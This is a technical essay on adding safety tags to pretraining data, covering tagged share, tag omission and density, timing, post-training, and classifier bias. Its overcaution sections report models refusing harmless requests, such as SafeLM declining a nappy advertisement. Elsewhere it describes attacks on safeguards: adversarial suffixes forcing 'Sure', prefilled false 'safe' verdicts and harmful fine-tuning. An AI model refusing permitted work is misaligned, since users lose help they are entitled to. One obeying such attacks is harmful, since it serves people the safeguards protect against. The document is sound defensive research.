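An ordinary prompt contains no tag, and a model learns what a missing tag means from the untagged passages in its training data. The number of untagged passages depends on the tagged share, which is the fraction of all passages that carry a tag. The tagged share is easy to confuse with tag recall, the fraction of harmful passages that are tagged, and with tag density, the fraction of token positions inside a tagged passage that are tags.

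If a developer tags 4% of the passages in the running example, a perfect scorer gives 100% recall because the tags cover all 40 million harmful passages, while a scorer that picks passages at random gives only 4% recall. In either case, each tagged passage can contain one tag or ten.

Real corpora have the same ambiguity. When Minder and colleagues audited 975 documents that their classifier had rated most severe, they confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

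Repetition also changes the tagged share. Minder and colleagues drew on a corpus that repeats some documents two to seven times because of their quality, and they kept the repeats. If every harmless document in the running example appeared twice and every harmful one once, the harmful share of the training text would fall from 4% to about 2%. A developer should therefore measure the share after repetition.

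### From harmful text only to every sentence

The densities in the table assume 25 tokens per sentence and 1.3 tokens per word.

| Recipe | Text with a tag | Text without a tag | Tag density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 99% of sentences, as good or bad | A random 1% | About 4% |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, scores | 3.73% of samples as toxic, 17.3% as non-toxic | 79% | Under 1% |
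| Prabhumoye and colleagues, instructions | 3.73% of samples as toxic, 31.13% as non-toxic | 65% | Under 1% |
| Maini and colleagues | Unsafe segments | All safe text | About 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Every segment, as safe or unsafe | None | About 2% |

Most of the unlabeled text in the two middle recipes scored between the two toxicity thresholds. Prabhumoye and colleagues chose the rest at random and left it unlabeled so that the model would see both toxic and clean text with and without a label.

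Google's language model PaLM 2 (2023) is an early example of partial tagging in a commercial model. Korbak and colleagues report that it got good results for toxicity with control tokens added to "only a fraction of the pretraining data". They give neither the fraction nor the results, so the example doesn't help a developer decide how much data to tag.

Minder and colleagues split their written comments equally between flagged and harmless text, so a comment alone does not indicate harm. If harmless text is flagged by mistake, its comment can still describe it as harmless, whereas a fixed harmful tag would be wrong.

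### What a missing tag means

If a developer tags only harmful text and catches all of it, a missing tag implies that the text is safe. Leaving off some of the tags at random weakens this rule. Write h for the harmful share of the corpus and q for the fraction of harmful passages that keep their tags. With a perfect scorer and one tag at a fixed place in each passage,

p(tag | x) = q · p(harmful | x)

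harmful share of untagged text = (1 − q)·h / (1 − q·h)

For the running example, this gives:

| Harmful passages that keep their tag | Tagged share | Highest possible tag probability | Harmful share of untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 10% | 3.6% |

If half the harmful passages lose their tags, even an open death threat is tagged only half the time, so the model can learn at most a 50% tag probability for it. The untagged data then contains 20 million harmful passages as well as the 960 million harmless ones. If tags are inserted at random before 5% of the words in a tagged passage, the highest tag probability the model can learn falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

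The lower ceiling makes the tag only a little less useful as a warning. Random omission multiplies every tag probability by the same factor q, so SafeBeam ranks the candidates as before, and a developer who knows q can divide by it to recover the original probabilities. The main drawback of omission is in ordinary generation, when the context contains no tag and the model imitates untagged text, 2% of which is now harmful.

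The benefit is that the model learns to recognise harm that nobody has marked. Suppose the words of a passage make it 90% likely to be harmful, but the place for the tag has gone by without one. The chance that the passage is harmful is then

(1 − q) × 0.9 / (1 − q × 0.9)

Suppose 90% of the passages that begin with a threat are harmful, and no safe passages are tagged. If half the harmful passages keep their tags, an untagged passage that begins with a threat has an 82% chance of being harmful. The chance is 47% if nine in ten keep their tags, and zero if all of them do. A model that had learned this last pattern perfectly would treat a threatening prompt as safe text merely because it had no tag.

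No model learns exactly that, because every classifier misses some harmful passages. The low threshold in the running example has a recall of 90%, so it already leaves 4 million harmful passages untagged. These are probably subtler than average, which makes them poorer practice than a random sample of harmful passages. Still, a developer who tags only harmful text has little reason to leave many more untagged on purpose.

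Leaving some passages untagged does much less damage when the developer uses both a safe tag and a harmful tag. If the developer removes a random 10% of each, 100 million passages have no tag, and 4% of those are harmful, the same share as in the whole corpus. A missing tag then provides no information about harm, and the share of harmful text among passages tagged safe doesn't change.

### Leaving tags off sentences or whole documents

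Korbak and colleagues left the good or bad token off a random 1% of sentences. They found that this brought the model's predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's with a negligible loss of alignment, though they publish no figures for either effect. Their explanation is that text from GPT-3 has no such tokens, so it is unlike the training data when every sentence is tagged.

Part of the gain may come from how the models were tested. For the toxicity and personal-data models, the researchers put one good token before each GPT-3 sample and none before its later sentences. A model that had never seen untagged sentences would do badly on those later sentences for reasons unrelated to its general ability.

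An omission rate of 1% also gives the model very little training on longer untagged text. The 3.32 billion training tokens contain about 133 million sentences of 25 tokens, of which 1.3 million are untagged, but three untagged sentences in a row occur only about 130 times. The model therefore almost never trains on an untagged paragraph or document, although that is what an ordinary user supplies. In the experiments with web addresses, leaving the address off 10% of whole documents was enough to keep the model working without one.

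Leaving whole documents untagged makes the tag's probability less reliable as a warning. Suppose 10% of documents have no tags and the scorer is perfect. Once a clearly harmful passage appears without its tag, the document must be an untagged one, so the ideal probability of any later tag in it drops to zero. If the developer instead removes 10% of tags from individual passages at random, the ideal probability stays at 90% for each new harmful passage.

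Omitting tags from whole documents therefore suits tags that the developer supplies in the prompt, while omitting them from individual passages suits tags that a decoder reads. When a corpus repeats a document, the developer can leave the tag off one copy so that the model trains on the same text with and without it.

### How much clean text needs a label

When a developer uses a pair of tags, most of the tagged text is safe, and labelling only some of that safe text can save effort. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this with their written instructions. They labelled 11%, 50% or 90% of the low-toxicity samples, and in every case put the toxic label on 3.73% of all samples. The table shows how much each option reduced the chance of a toxic continuation relative to ordinary pretraining, averaged over the shorter and longer training runs.

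| Low-toxicity samples with a label | All samples with a label | 357 million parameters, label supplied | 1.3 billion parameters, label supplied | Both sizes, no label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.5% | 32% | 56% | 10% |
| 50% | 21% | 51% | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 63% | 8% |

The smaller model needed labels on most of the clean text, while the larger one got most of the benefit with only 11% labeled. This suggests that bigger models can learn a label from a smaller share of the data. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Prabhumoye and colleagues trained their 8.3-billion-parameter model only with 90% labeled.

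The share of data tagged seems to matter more than the number of labelled samples. The longer run had about 1.6 times as many labelled samples as the shorter run, and its unlabelled text grew by the same factor. Yet at 11% coverage, the longer run showed a smaller reduction than the shorter one (27% versus 37% for the smaller model, and 51% versus 60% for the larger model).

Without a label in the prompt, the models trained on the most labelled text did slightly worse. One possible reason is that the absence of a label had become a sign of middling toxicity. At 11% coverage, 66% of the unlabelled samples had toxicity scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and the rest were mostly clean. At 90% coverage, 94% of the unlabelled samples had scores in that range. The drop in performance is only about two points, and each figure behind the averages comes from a single model.

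The experiment doesn't show how many harmful passages can go untagged, because the toxic label always covered 90% of the toxic samples. A developer could test this by training models with 100%, 90% and 50% of the harmful tags and comparing their output with and without a safe tag in the prompt.

### How many tags to put in a harmful passage

Maini and colleagues compared tag rates of 3%, 5% and 10% and found the lowest attack success rate at 5%. They describe 5% as a balance between the sparsity of the signal and its strength. The table shows what each rate means for a harmful passage of 100 words, where each word after the first has a chance of being preceded by a tag.

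| Tag rate | Average number of tags | Chance of no tag | Chance of no tag in the 15-word fraudster's line | Average number of places up to the first tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 5% | 65% | 32 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% | 49% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 23% | 10 |

A low tagging rate leaves more short passages unmarked. With a high rate, the first tag comes sooner, so there are fewer places where the model has to predict a tag from the words alone.

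More tags also add more noise. Even a perfect model can't predict random draws, so they add loss that training can't remove. This loss is about 13 nats per passage at a tagging rate of 3%, 20 at 5% and 32 at 10%, compared with roughly 300 for the text itself at 2.3 nats per token. A middle rate is therefore plausible, but the calculation doesn't show that it should be 5%.

The experimental evidence for 5% is also limited. Maini and colleagues don't publish the attack success rates at the three settings or the variation between repeated runs, so the advantage of 5% could be large or due to chance. They tested only models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, so the best rate for tags alone could be different. They also don't say whether this comparison used SafeBeam, which depends on the tag's probability far more than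 ordinary decoding does.

Passage length probably matters as well. The fraudster's line would need a tagging rate of 19% to have a 95% chance of at least one tag, and that rate would put about 19 tags in a 100-word passage. A developer with many short passages could instead guarantee one tag at a random position in each harmful passage and add more at a low rate.

Li and colleagues' test of segment lengths also varied tag density, from about 2.3% with a verdict every 100 words to 0.2% with one every 1,000, so it doesn't separate the effect of density from that of segment length.

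The developer also has to choose how much of the post-training data to tag. Maini and colleagues added "a small fraction (10%)" of tagged replies from a safety dataset and report no test of other amounts.

### What each recipe adds to the corpus

The next table applies the recipes to the running example's 100 billion tokens, assuming that a score label takes 6 tokens, that an instruction takes 12, and that Prabhumoye and colleagues' published shares apply to 50 million samples of 2,000 tokens. A safe verdict takes 3 tokens. An unsafe verdict takes about 6, including its category and the end-of-text token.

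| Recipe | Added tokens | Growth of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| One tag per harmful passage | 40 million | 0.04% |
| Score labels on 21% of samples | 63 million | 0.06% |
| Random tags before 5% of words in harmful passages | 150 million | 0.15% |
| Instructions on 35% of samples | 210 million | 0.2% |
| A verdict after every passage | 3.1 billion | 3.1% |
| A good or bad token before 99% of sentences | 4 billion | 4% |
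| A verdict and a 15-word hint after every passage | 23 billion | 23% |

The added length depends mainly on whether safe text gets tags and how long the tagged units are. Labelling 35% of the samples adds little because each label covers 2,000 tokens. The sentence tokens add the most of any plain tag, even though each is only one token long. If the developer can train on only 100 billion tokens in total, the sentence tokens displace about 3.8 billion tokens of text. The hints displace more than 18 billion, which is hard to justify unless the developer particularly needs protection against the attacks that the hints helped defend against.

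Tags can also increase the computation needed after training. A 500-word reply from a model with safety reflections contains about five verdicts, plus one on the user's request, which together add 18 extra tokens in about 650. Random harmful tags don't lengthen a reply, but using them with SafeBeam makes each new token take far more computation.

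## When tags enter training

A developer who starts tagging partway through pretraining also tags less text, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of the tagged share. The table applies four starting points to the running example, assuming a perfect scorer and harmful passages spread evenly over the training run. The developer can either leave harmful passages that come before the starting point untagged or remove them.

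| Share of training before tags start | Harmful passages with a tag | Earlier harmful passages, untagged or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 million | 0 |
| 20% | 32 million | 8 million |
| 60% | 16 million | 24 million |
| 90% | 4 million | 36 million |

Adding tags late in pretraining takes fewer resources, because the developer needs to score only the last part of the corpus and can try several kinds of tag on copies of one partly trained model. It is also the only option for a developer who starts from a model that another company pretrained. Adding tags early trains the model on more tagged text.

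### Starting after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining

In the main experiment on timing, Sam and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. One model's data included tags, rewritten harmful text and example refusals from the start. Two others trained only on safe text until this material was added after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the fourth trained only on safe text throughout. All four then went through the same post-training and benign fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

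They generated replies both by ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which drops continuations that are likely to lead to a tag. The table shows which start gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an added string | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

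The paper charts the rates but doesn't give exact figures. After post-training, they were all about 6% or lower, so timing mattered little at that stage. The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, where the researchers concluded that starting at 0% or 20% was better. This suggests that 60% was too late for safety that has to survive further training.

Adding tags early generally works better with SafeBeam, but the last row is an exception. In this attack, the added string is chosen to make the model begin its reply with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models whose tags entered training at 20% or 60% resisted the attack much better than the one whose tags entered at 0%. Sam and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it. The search for the string tried only to make "Sure" more probable. A determined attacker with access to the weights could also try to make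 the tag less probable, which is a harder target.

Starting early had little effect on helpfulness. With ordinary sampling, the models with earlier starts complied slightly more often with harmless requests, but SafeBeam reversed this. General ability hardly changed either. The average score on standard tests was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text.

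Gaps of a point or so may be due to chance. The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from five rounds of generating replies, and SafeBeam produces the same reply every time, so neither shows how much results would vary between pretraining runs. Repeating those runs is expensive. In Manifund's *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a 2026 funding proposal, researchers ask for about $773,000, nearly all of it for computing, to test safety training without tags at five points in pretraining, with two pretraining runs for each of two model sizes.

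### What else changes with a later start

In Sam and colleagues' experiment, tags, rewritten text and refusals could appear during 600 billion tokens of training if they were introduced at the beginning, 480 billion if introduced 20% of the way through, and 240 billion if introduced at 60%. SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start, possibly because that model saw the most tags. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started later did better despite having less safety data, so the amount of data can't explain their advantage.

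The models that started using tags late had trained on safe text until then, whereas an ordinary model has already trained on untagged harmful text by the time a developer adds tags. In the running example, starting tags at 60% on the raw corpus would leave 24 million harmful passages untagged, and 2.4% of all untagged text would be harmful. The experiment removes those passages, so its results for a start at 60% may be too optimistic for a developer who begins with raw text.

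The third difficulty is that the tags were introduced together with the rewritten text and the refusals. To isolate the tags' effect, Sam and colleagues trained a second series of models on the same schedule, with the rewriting and refusals but no tags. In that series, starting earlier made it only slightly easier for a linear probe to tell safe from harmful text. The gain was larger with tags. This suggests that tags in particular benefit from an early start, but the comparison measured the models' internal activations, not their replies.

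Comparing the two ways of generating text gives a second clue. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag, so the model's behaviour there probably depends mostly on the rewritten text and refusals. SafeBeam uses the tag at every step. If the tag takes longer to learn than the other material, SafeBeam should gain more than ordinary sampling from an early start, and it did in three of the four tests. But SafeBeam also needs safe continuations to choose from, and the model learns to produce those from the rest of the safety data.

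Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may become more durably safe if it first absorbs general safe text. They compare this with the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. No run in the experiment tests this hypothesis. The simplest test would train two models with the same rewriting and refusals, and with 16 million tagged harmful passages each. One model would see these passages throughout training, and the other would see them only in the last 40%. Every other harmful passage would be removed from both models' data. If the two models performed equally well with SafeBeam, the effect would depend on the number of tags rather than their timing.

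### Tagging late after ordinary pretraining

In an older experiment without a safe-text phase, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models on raw, untagged text for 50% or 90% of their 3.32 billion tokens, then added the good and bad tokens for the rest. They called this fine-tuning, but the models saw the same documents in the same order as in the full pretraining runs, so it amounts to starting the tags late.

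| Tags present for | Detected personal data per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 1.3 |
| The last 1.66 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| The last 300 million tokens | 2.3 |

The paper's text gives the length of the shortest run as "3.3B tokens", which must be a misprint, because 3.3 billion tokens is the entire training set. The method description gives 300 million, and a chart gives 330 million. The text also describes tagging throughout training as "two to three times more effective" than the shortest run, but the published scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

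In ordinary generation, neither model tagged only from a later point in training matched the model tagged throughout on personal data, toxicity or code style. The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts designed to extract personal data. This attack took ten rounds to bring the model tagged throughout to the score that a late-tagged model reached after one. Tagging throughout also gave better results on toxicity.

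These results again mix the effects of timing and quantity, since the shortest run had less than a tenth of the tagged text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives during training. The late runs also had to recover from the disruption of new tokens and a reset learning rate, and this recovery took up about a third of the shortest run. Still, the experiment is a realistic warning for anyone who plans to add tags to an existing model, because even the shortest run used about 10% of the training budget, and the researchers point out that ordinary fine-tuning often uses less than 2%.

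Starting early seems to matter less for safety data without tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in written scenarios. When the documents were present throughout training, the base model's share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and most of the benefit remained when they appeared only in the last 10% of training. After post-training, the share was 13.2% with the documents throughout and 15.2% with them only at the very end.

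One likely reason for the difference is that the documents use ordinary words, which a model already understands by the last tenth of training, while it still has to learn what a new special token means. The tests also measured different things, and choosing the better of two actions is easier than resisting an attack.

### Adding tags only in fine-tuning

Tags can be introduced as late as post-training. Maini and colleagues compared their full method with a model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained with the harmfulness tag only in post-training. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the full method and about 30% for the other model. They conclude that adding the tag in fine-tuning is brittle.

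Much of that gap is unrelated to when the tags appeared, because the 8% model was also pretrained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, which the 30% model apparently lacked. It would be fairer to compare each tagged model with the most similar model trained without tags.

| Where the tags were added | Without tags | With tags | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, on top of the other safety data | 20.0% | 8.4% | 58% |
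| Post-training, after ordinary pretraining | 38.8% | About 30% | About 23% |

Using tags in pretraining still gives better results, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures. The first row also includes the effect of SafeBeam, and Maini and colleagues don't say whether they used it on the model in the second row. If they didn't, SafeBeam alone might explain the remaining difference.

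Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their safety reflections. Both models learned to write verdicts in post-training, but only one also had verdicts in its pretraining data. The researchers tested how well each model could classify harmful replies.

| Reflections in | Harmful replies recognised (recall) | Flagged replies that were harmful (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.35% | 97.75% |
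| Pretraining and post-training | 91.22% | 94.89% |

For every 100 harmful replies, the model with reflections in both stages missed about 9 and wrongly flagged about 5 safe ones, while the other model missed about 20 and wrongly flagged about 2. Including reflections in pretraining made the model more likely to call a reply unsafe and also better at telling harmful replies from safe ones. The F1 score rose from 88.2% to 93.0% because the gain in recall outweighed the loss of precision.

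The extra practice in pretraining also made the model more resistant to attack. On one set of harmful requests with an added string, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time with reflections in both stages and 7.4% with reflections in post-training only. In the experiment with invented drugs, an attacker began the model's reply with a false verdict of "safe". This worked 7.6% of the time when the model had seen verdicts in both stages and 44.2% when it had seen them only in post-training. In a harder version of the task, where a drug acts through an intermediate change in the body, the rates were 16.8% and 64.2%.

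The fine-tuning results were more mixed. Both models stayed safe after training on mathematics problems, as long as the provider mixed in some of its own examples and forced the first verdict. They differed only when the attacker fine-tuned them on harmful answers: the model that had learned verdicts only in post-training quickly lost them. A provider that doesn't let customers train on harmful data would therefore gain less from including reflections in pretraining.

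The advantage in classification also shrank as models grew. From 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the version with reflections in both stages was always better, but the version with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues think that larger models can learn to judge safety from fewer examples. They suggest adding reflections only to a later part of the pretraining corpus, which would save most of the labelling cost, but have not tested this. Their largest model is far smaller than current commercial ones, so the gap could be negligible at that scale or level off before it closes.

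### Keeping the tag alive in post-training

A model that has learned a tag in pretraining can lose it in post-training if none of the examples contain it. How quickly this happens depends on how strongly the model expects the tag. When the next token in the training data is something other than the tag, the slope of the loss with respect to the tag's score is

∂loss / ∂(score of the tag) = p(tag | context)

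When a training example doesn't contain the tag, the training step lowers the tag's score in proportion to the probability the model assigned it. In a helpful reply about soup, a randomly placed tag might have a probability of 0.0001, so the effect is negligible. In a harmful reply without tags, the probability could be 0.05, which would make the effect 500 times as strong. Ordinary helpful examples and refusals should therefore do little direct damage to a randomly placed tag. They can still damage it indirectly by changing the internal activations the model uses to calculate the tag's probability.

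Safety reflections are easier to train away. The model has learned to produce a verdict after every passage, so it gives the opening marker a probability close to 1 at those points, and each training reply that continues without the marker produces a nearly maximal gradient against it. This may be why the reflections stopped working when post-training included none, and it would also explain the damage from customers' fine-tuning data.

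Li and colleagues therefore put reflections in every post-training reply, while Maini and colleagues add a limited number of tagged replies. Maini and colleagues' figure of 10% could mean 10% of the post-training data or 10% of the tagged replies available from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. A developer who copies their method should measure the tag's probability on a fixed set of harmful and harmless replies before and after post-training, and add more tagged examples if the gap between the two groups has narrowed.

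Tagged examples teach the model to write the added replies as well as mark them, and those replies are presumably harmful because the tag belongs only in harmful text. This did no visible harm in the tests by Maini and colleagues, where the tagged model with SafeBeam complied with none of the direct harmful requests after post-training. A developer could avoid the risk by computing the loss only on the tags in these replies. The model would then also need harmless replies with the loss computed at the same positions, or it would learn to predict the tag everywhere.

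If the pretraining data uses both safe and harmful tags, the safe tag should come before every acceptable reply in post-training, as it will in deployment. Otherwise the model learns to write assistant replies without the tag, and will have had little training on replies that follow it.

### If the final model will run without tags

Some models will run in software that doesn't supply a tag or read the tag's probability. This is normal when a company releases the weights, because most users will choose ordinary sampling. The developer then has to decide whether tagging is worthwhile.

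The evidence is discouraging. Li and colleagues' reflections gave no protection against a supplied opening when post-training contained no reflections. Attacks that added a string succeeded more often than with ordinary pretraining on one set of requests (60.2% compared with 35.7%) and about equally often on another. Prabhumoye and colleagues' labels also reduced toxicity less than filtering did when nobody supplied a label. Sam and colleagues' models became safer under ordinary sampling, but the rewritten text and refusals could account for that.

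A developer in this position should probably rewrite or remove harmful text rather than tag it. Tagging makes more sense if the developer will also run the model on its own servers with SafeBeam or a similar method. It can then tag from the start, keep tagged examples in post-training, and set the tag's probability to zero wherever the model runs with ordinary sampling, so users never see the tag.

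If every passage is tagged safe or harmful, the model also needs practice on untagged text. In the experiments with web addresses, leaving the address off about 10% of documents was enough. Post-training on untagged replies also provides some of this practice, but it can make the model forget the tags. The developer therefore needs to repeat the safety tests after post-training, using the decoding method that users will get, because a model that is safe with SafeBeam may not be safe without it.

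## Testing which idea of harm the model learned

An attack success rate measures how often a model helps with harmful requests, but we can't tell from it what the model has learned the harmfulness tag to mean. Harm in a corpus is correlated with other features. Threats often contain swear words, fraud manuals appear on particular forums, and instructions for poisoning someone name drugs. A model can predict most tags from these features, and the loss is the same whether it relies on them or recognises the harm itself.

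| What the tag could mean | Design choice that favours it | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rude words | A toxicity classifier trained on online comments and applied to single sentences | A polite fraud script and a friendly message full of swearing |
| A sensitive topic | A low threshold, or a phrase list that tags every mention of a subject | Instructions for poisoning someone and a first-aid page on the same poison |
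| A dialect or a named group | A classifier whose examples of abuse often contain that dialect or name | The same harmless sentence in two dialects, or about two groups |
| A type of website | One tag for a whole document | The same passage under the heading of a forum and of a newspaper |
| Unsuitability for children | A rubric written for schools, with a threshold of 1 | A scam in simple, clean language and a wine guide |
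| Help in causing harm | Scoring in context, by what a reader could do with the text | The fraudster's line and a bank's warning about the same trick |

Most of these tests need both a harmless passage that has the feature and a harmful passage that lacks it. A high tag probability on the harmless passage shows that the feature alone is enough to produce the tag, and a low probability on the harmful passage shows that the tag depends on the feature. The fraudster's line is a useful harmful passage because it is polite, names no group and contains no adult themes.

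The scorers themselves fail to distinguish some of these ideas. Li and colleagues compared three of them on XSTest, a set of requests that includes harmless ones that look dangerous. All three had the same recall, catching 97.0% of the unsafe requests, but the gte-large classifier released by Maini and colleagues accepted only 62.9% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard accepted 85.3% and a general language model 87.1%. The gte-large classifier was trained on web text and comments, which may put it at a disadvantage on requests. Its result also depends on the score threshold for calling a request unsafe, which the paper doesn't give.

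### MedSafetyWorld, where harm has an exact definition

People disagree about what is harmful, so nobody can compare a model's idea of harm with a correct one on web text. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in MedSafetyWorld, their experiment with invented drug effects. A program links 10,000 made-up compounds to 1,500 health outcomes, marks some outcomes as unsafe and turns the links into sentences. Whether a sentence is harmful depends on the outcome and the direction of the statement.

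| Direction | Safe outcome, such as lower blood pressure | Unsafe outcome, such as heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| From a drug to its outcome | Harmless | Harmless |
| From an outcome to a drug that causes it | Harmless | Harmful |

A tag would wrongly cover side effects if it meant "heart failure and similar topics", and ordinary prescriptions if it meant "naming a drug for an outcome".

The researchers pretrained a 135-million-parameter model in each of five settings and taught all five to refuse harmful questions. For the attack that supplies the opening of the model's response, they tried a false verdict of "safe" and the word "The", and counted whichever worked better. A dash marks a result that the paper gives only in a chart.

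| Pretraining data | Attack success, opening supplied | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of statement | – | – | – |
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Every statement about an unsafe outcome deleted | Near 0% | Near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| Harmful statements deleted, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

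Deleting the whole topic stopped the attacks but also kept the model from learning the side effects that patients ask about. Rewriting was less effective than either kind of deletion against both attacks, although each rewritten statement described the outcome as dangerous. The rewritten text apparently still connected the outcome with the drug, so the model could learn the answer along with the warning.

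The model with reflections seems to have learned more than a topic. The accuracy test covers three kinds of harmless question, and the paper lists 500 test examples per class. If the three kinds count equally, a model that refused either every question about an unsafe outcome or every request to name a drug could score at most 66.7%. This model scored 75.0%, so it must have answered at least a quarter of the questions of each kind.

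That is evidence against both shortcuts, but the model may have learned the distinction in post-training. All five models refused direct harmful questions, so each had learned it in some form, and the reflections helped preserve it under the attacks. The model with reflections also saw no harmful statements in pretraining, and the paper doesn't specify which statements, if any, got an unsafe verdict then. If the statements about side effects did, pretraining taught the model to judge by topic and post-training corrected this, but if none did, pretraining taught only the habit of writing verdicts.

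The direction of a statement is also a proxy for intent. Either a poisoner or a doctor whose patient has developed heart failure might ask which drugs cause it. One of the paper's samples of harmful text is a clinical report that traces a patient's condition to two drugs. To test intent, researchers could attach a reason to each question and make the correct verdict depend on that reason.

The fine-tuning column also needs caution, because two appendices describe the fine-tuning data differently, one as harmless questions that ask for a drug and the other as questions about the effect of two drugs together. Questions that ask for a drug would make the attack harsher, because they train the model to give the form of answer it has to refuse.

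### Linear probes and the scorer's opinion

Researchers can also look for an idea of harm inside the model. Sam and colleagues used linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web passages, and the probes did this best in models that had seen tags from the start of pretraining. The researchers measured the separation as AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe passage above a random safe one (guessing gives 0.5). The separation was clearer in the last layer than in the first or middle one.

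However, the labels for this test were GPT-4o-mini's scores under the rubric of Maini and colleagues. One of the two scorers that produced the tags was trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores, and the other used the same rubric. A model trained on the tags learns to predict those scorers' ratings, so a probe should recover the ratings from it more easily, whether or not the model has learned anything else about harm.

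Suppose GPT-4o-mini and a panel of people label 1,000 passages and agree on 900. A probe that always gives GPT-4o-mini's label will match the panel on 90% of the passages, which looks like a good result, but a probe that has fully learned the panel's idea of harm will also match GPT-4o-mini on 90%. Both probes give the same labels on the 900 passages, so the researchers have to check whose labels the probe matches on the other 100.

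A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Most models probably represent the difference between medicine and cooking, and if unsafe passages were more often medical, a probe could score well by detecting the subject rather than the harm. Testing the probe on safe and unsafe passages about the same subject would prevent this.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that confuses a topic with harm is likely to refuse harmless questions about the topic. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests about controversial or harmful-sounding subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. The safety-pretrained models were at least as helpful as the ordinary one. However, in their introduction, Maini and colleagues report "modest impacts on helpfulness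 via over-refusal" and cite the section containing this test, so the result may be less clear than it looks.

Li and colleagues found that the released SafeLM model scored 13% on IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, compared with 27% for ordinary pretraining and 28% for safety reflections. They attribute the low score to excessive refusals. When SafeLM refused to write the nappy advertisement, one reason it gave was the connection with children's products. The model seems to have linked a subject with harm, though a single reply is weak evidence.

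Refusal tests measure the whole model. SafeLM was trained on example refusals and moral lessons as well as tagged data, so an unnecessary refusal could come from any of these. A developer can narrow down the cause by writing a helpful answer to each harmless request and measuring the probability the model gives the tag at each point in the answer. If the probability is high, the model has probably learned to apply the tag to the subject itself. If it is low, the refusal examples are a more likely cause.

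The requests also have to be about sensitive enough topics. Sam and colleagues measured refusals on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A model could answer nearly all of these and still treat every question about medicines or weapons as harmful.

### Dialects and named groups

Toxicity classifiers have long tended to mistake dialects and the names of groups for abuse. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues examined the output of their most strictly filtered model and found that 30.2% of the texts Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

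They also prompted models with tweets in African American English and tweets labeled "White-aligned English" in the dataset. The classifier columns below show the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The rater columns show the average human rating, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

| Prompts | Classifier, ordinary model | Classifier, filtered model | Raters, ordinary model | Raters, filtered model |
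|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

According to the classifier, both models wrote more toxic text after the African American prompts. The human raters found no clear difference, although they judged only 100 texts in each setting.

Filtering by the classifier's scores also made the models worse at African American English. The ordinary model already had a higher loss on African American tweets than on the others (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering raised the loss more on the African American tweets. Filtering also raised the loss more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, though the ordinary model had predicted both equally well. Xu and colleagues (2021) likewise found that detoxification affected African American English more.

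Tagging would keep the dialect in the training data, but it would put the harmful tag on too much of it. Steering towards safe text would then steer away from the dialect, and the average loss might not reveal this. Welbl and colleagues prove a related result for filters that accept or reject a model's finished texts. If every text has at least a chance ε of acceptance, the filter can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most

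−(ln ε) / n

per token. Consider a filter that accepts every text except those about women, which it accepts one time in a hundred. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token, although the filter has removed nearly all the writing about women.

Recent tests find the same bias in classifiers and reward models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. On average, the classifier rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English and scored it 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American Language. Neither study covers Qwen3Guard or the gte classifiers, so a developer who tags with one of them should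 compare its scores on the two kinds of English.

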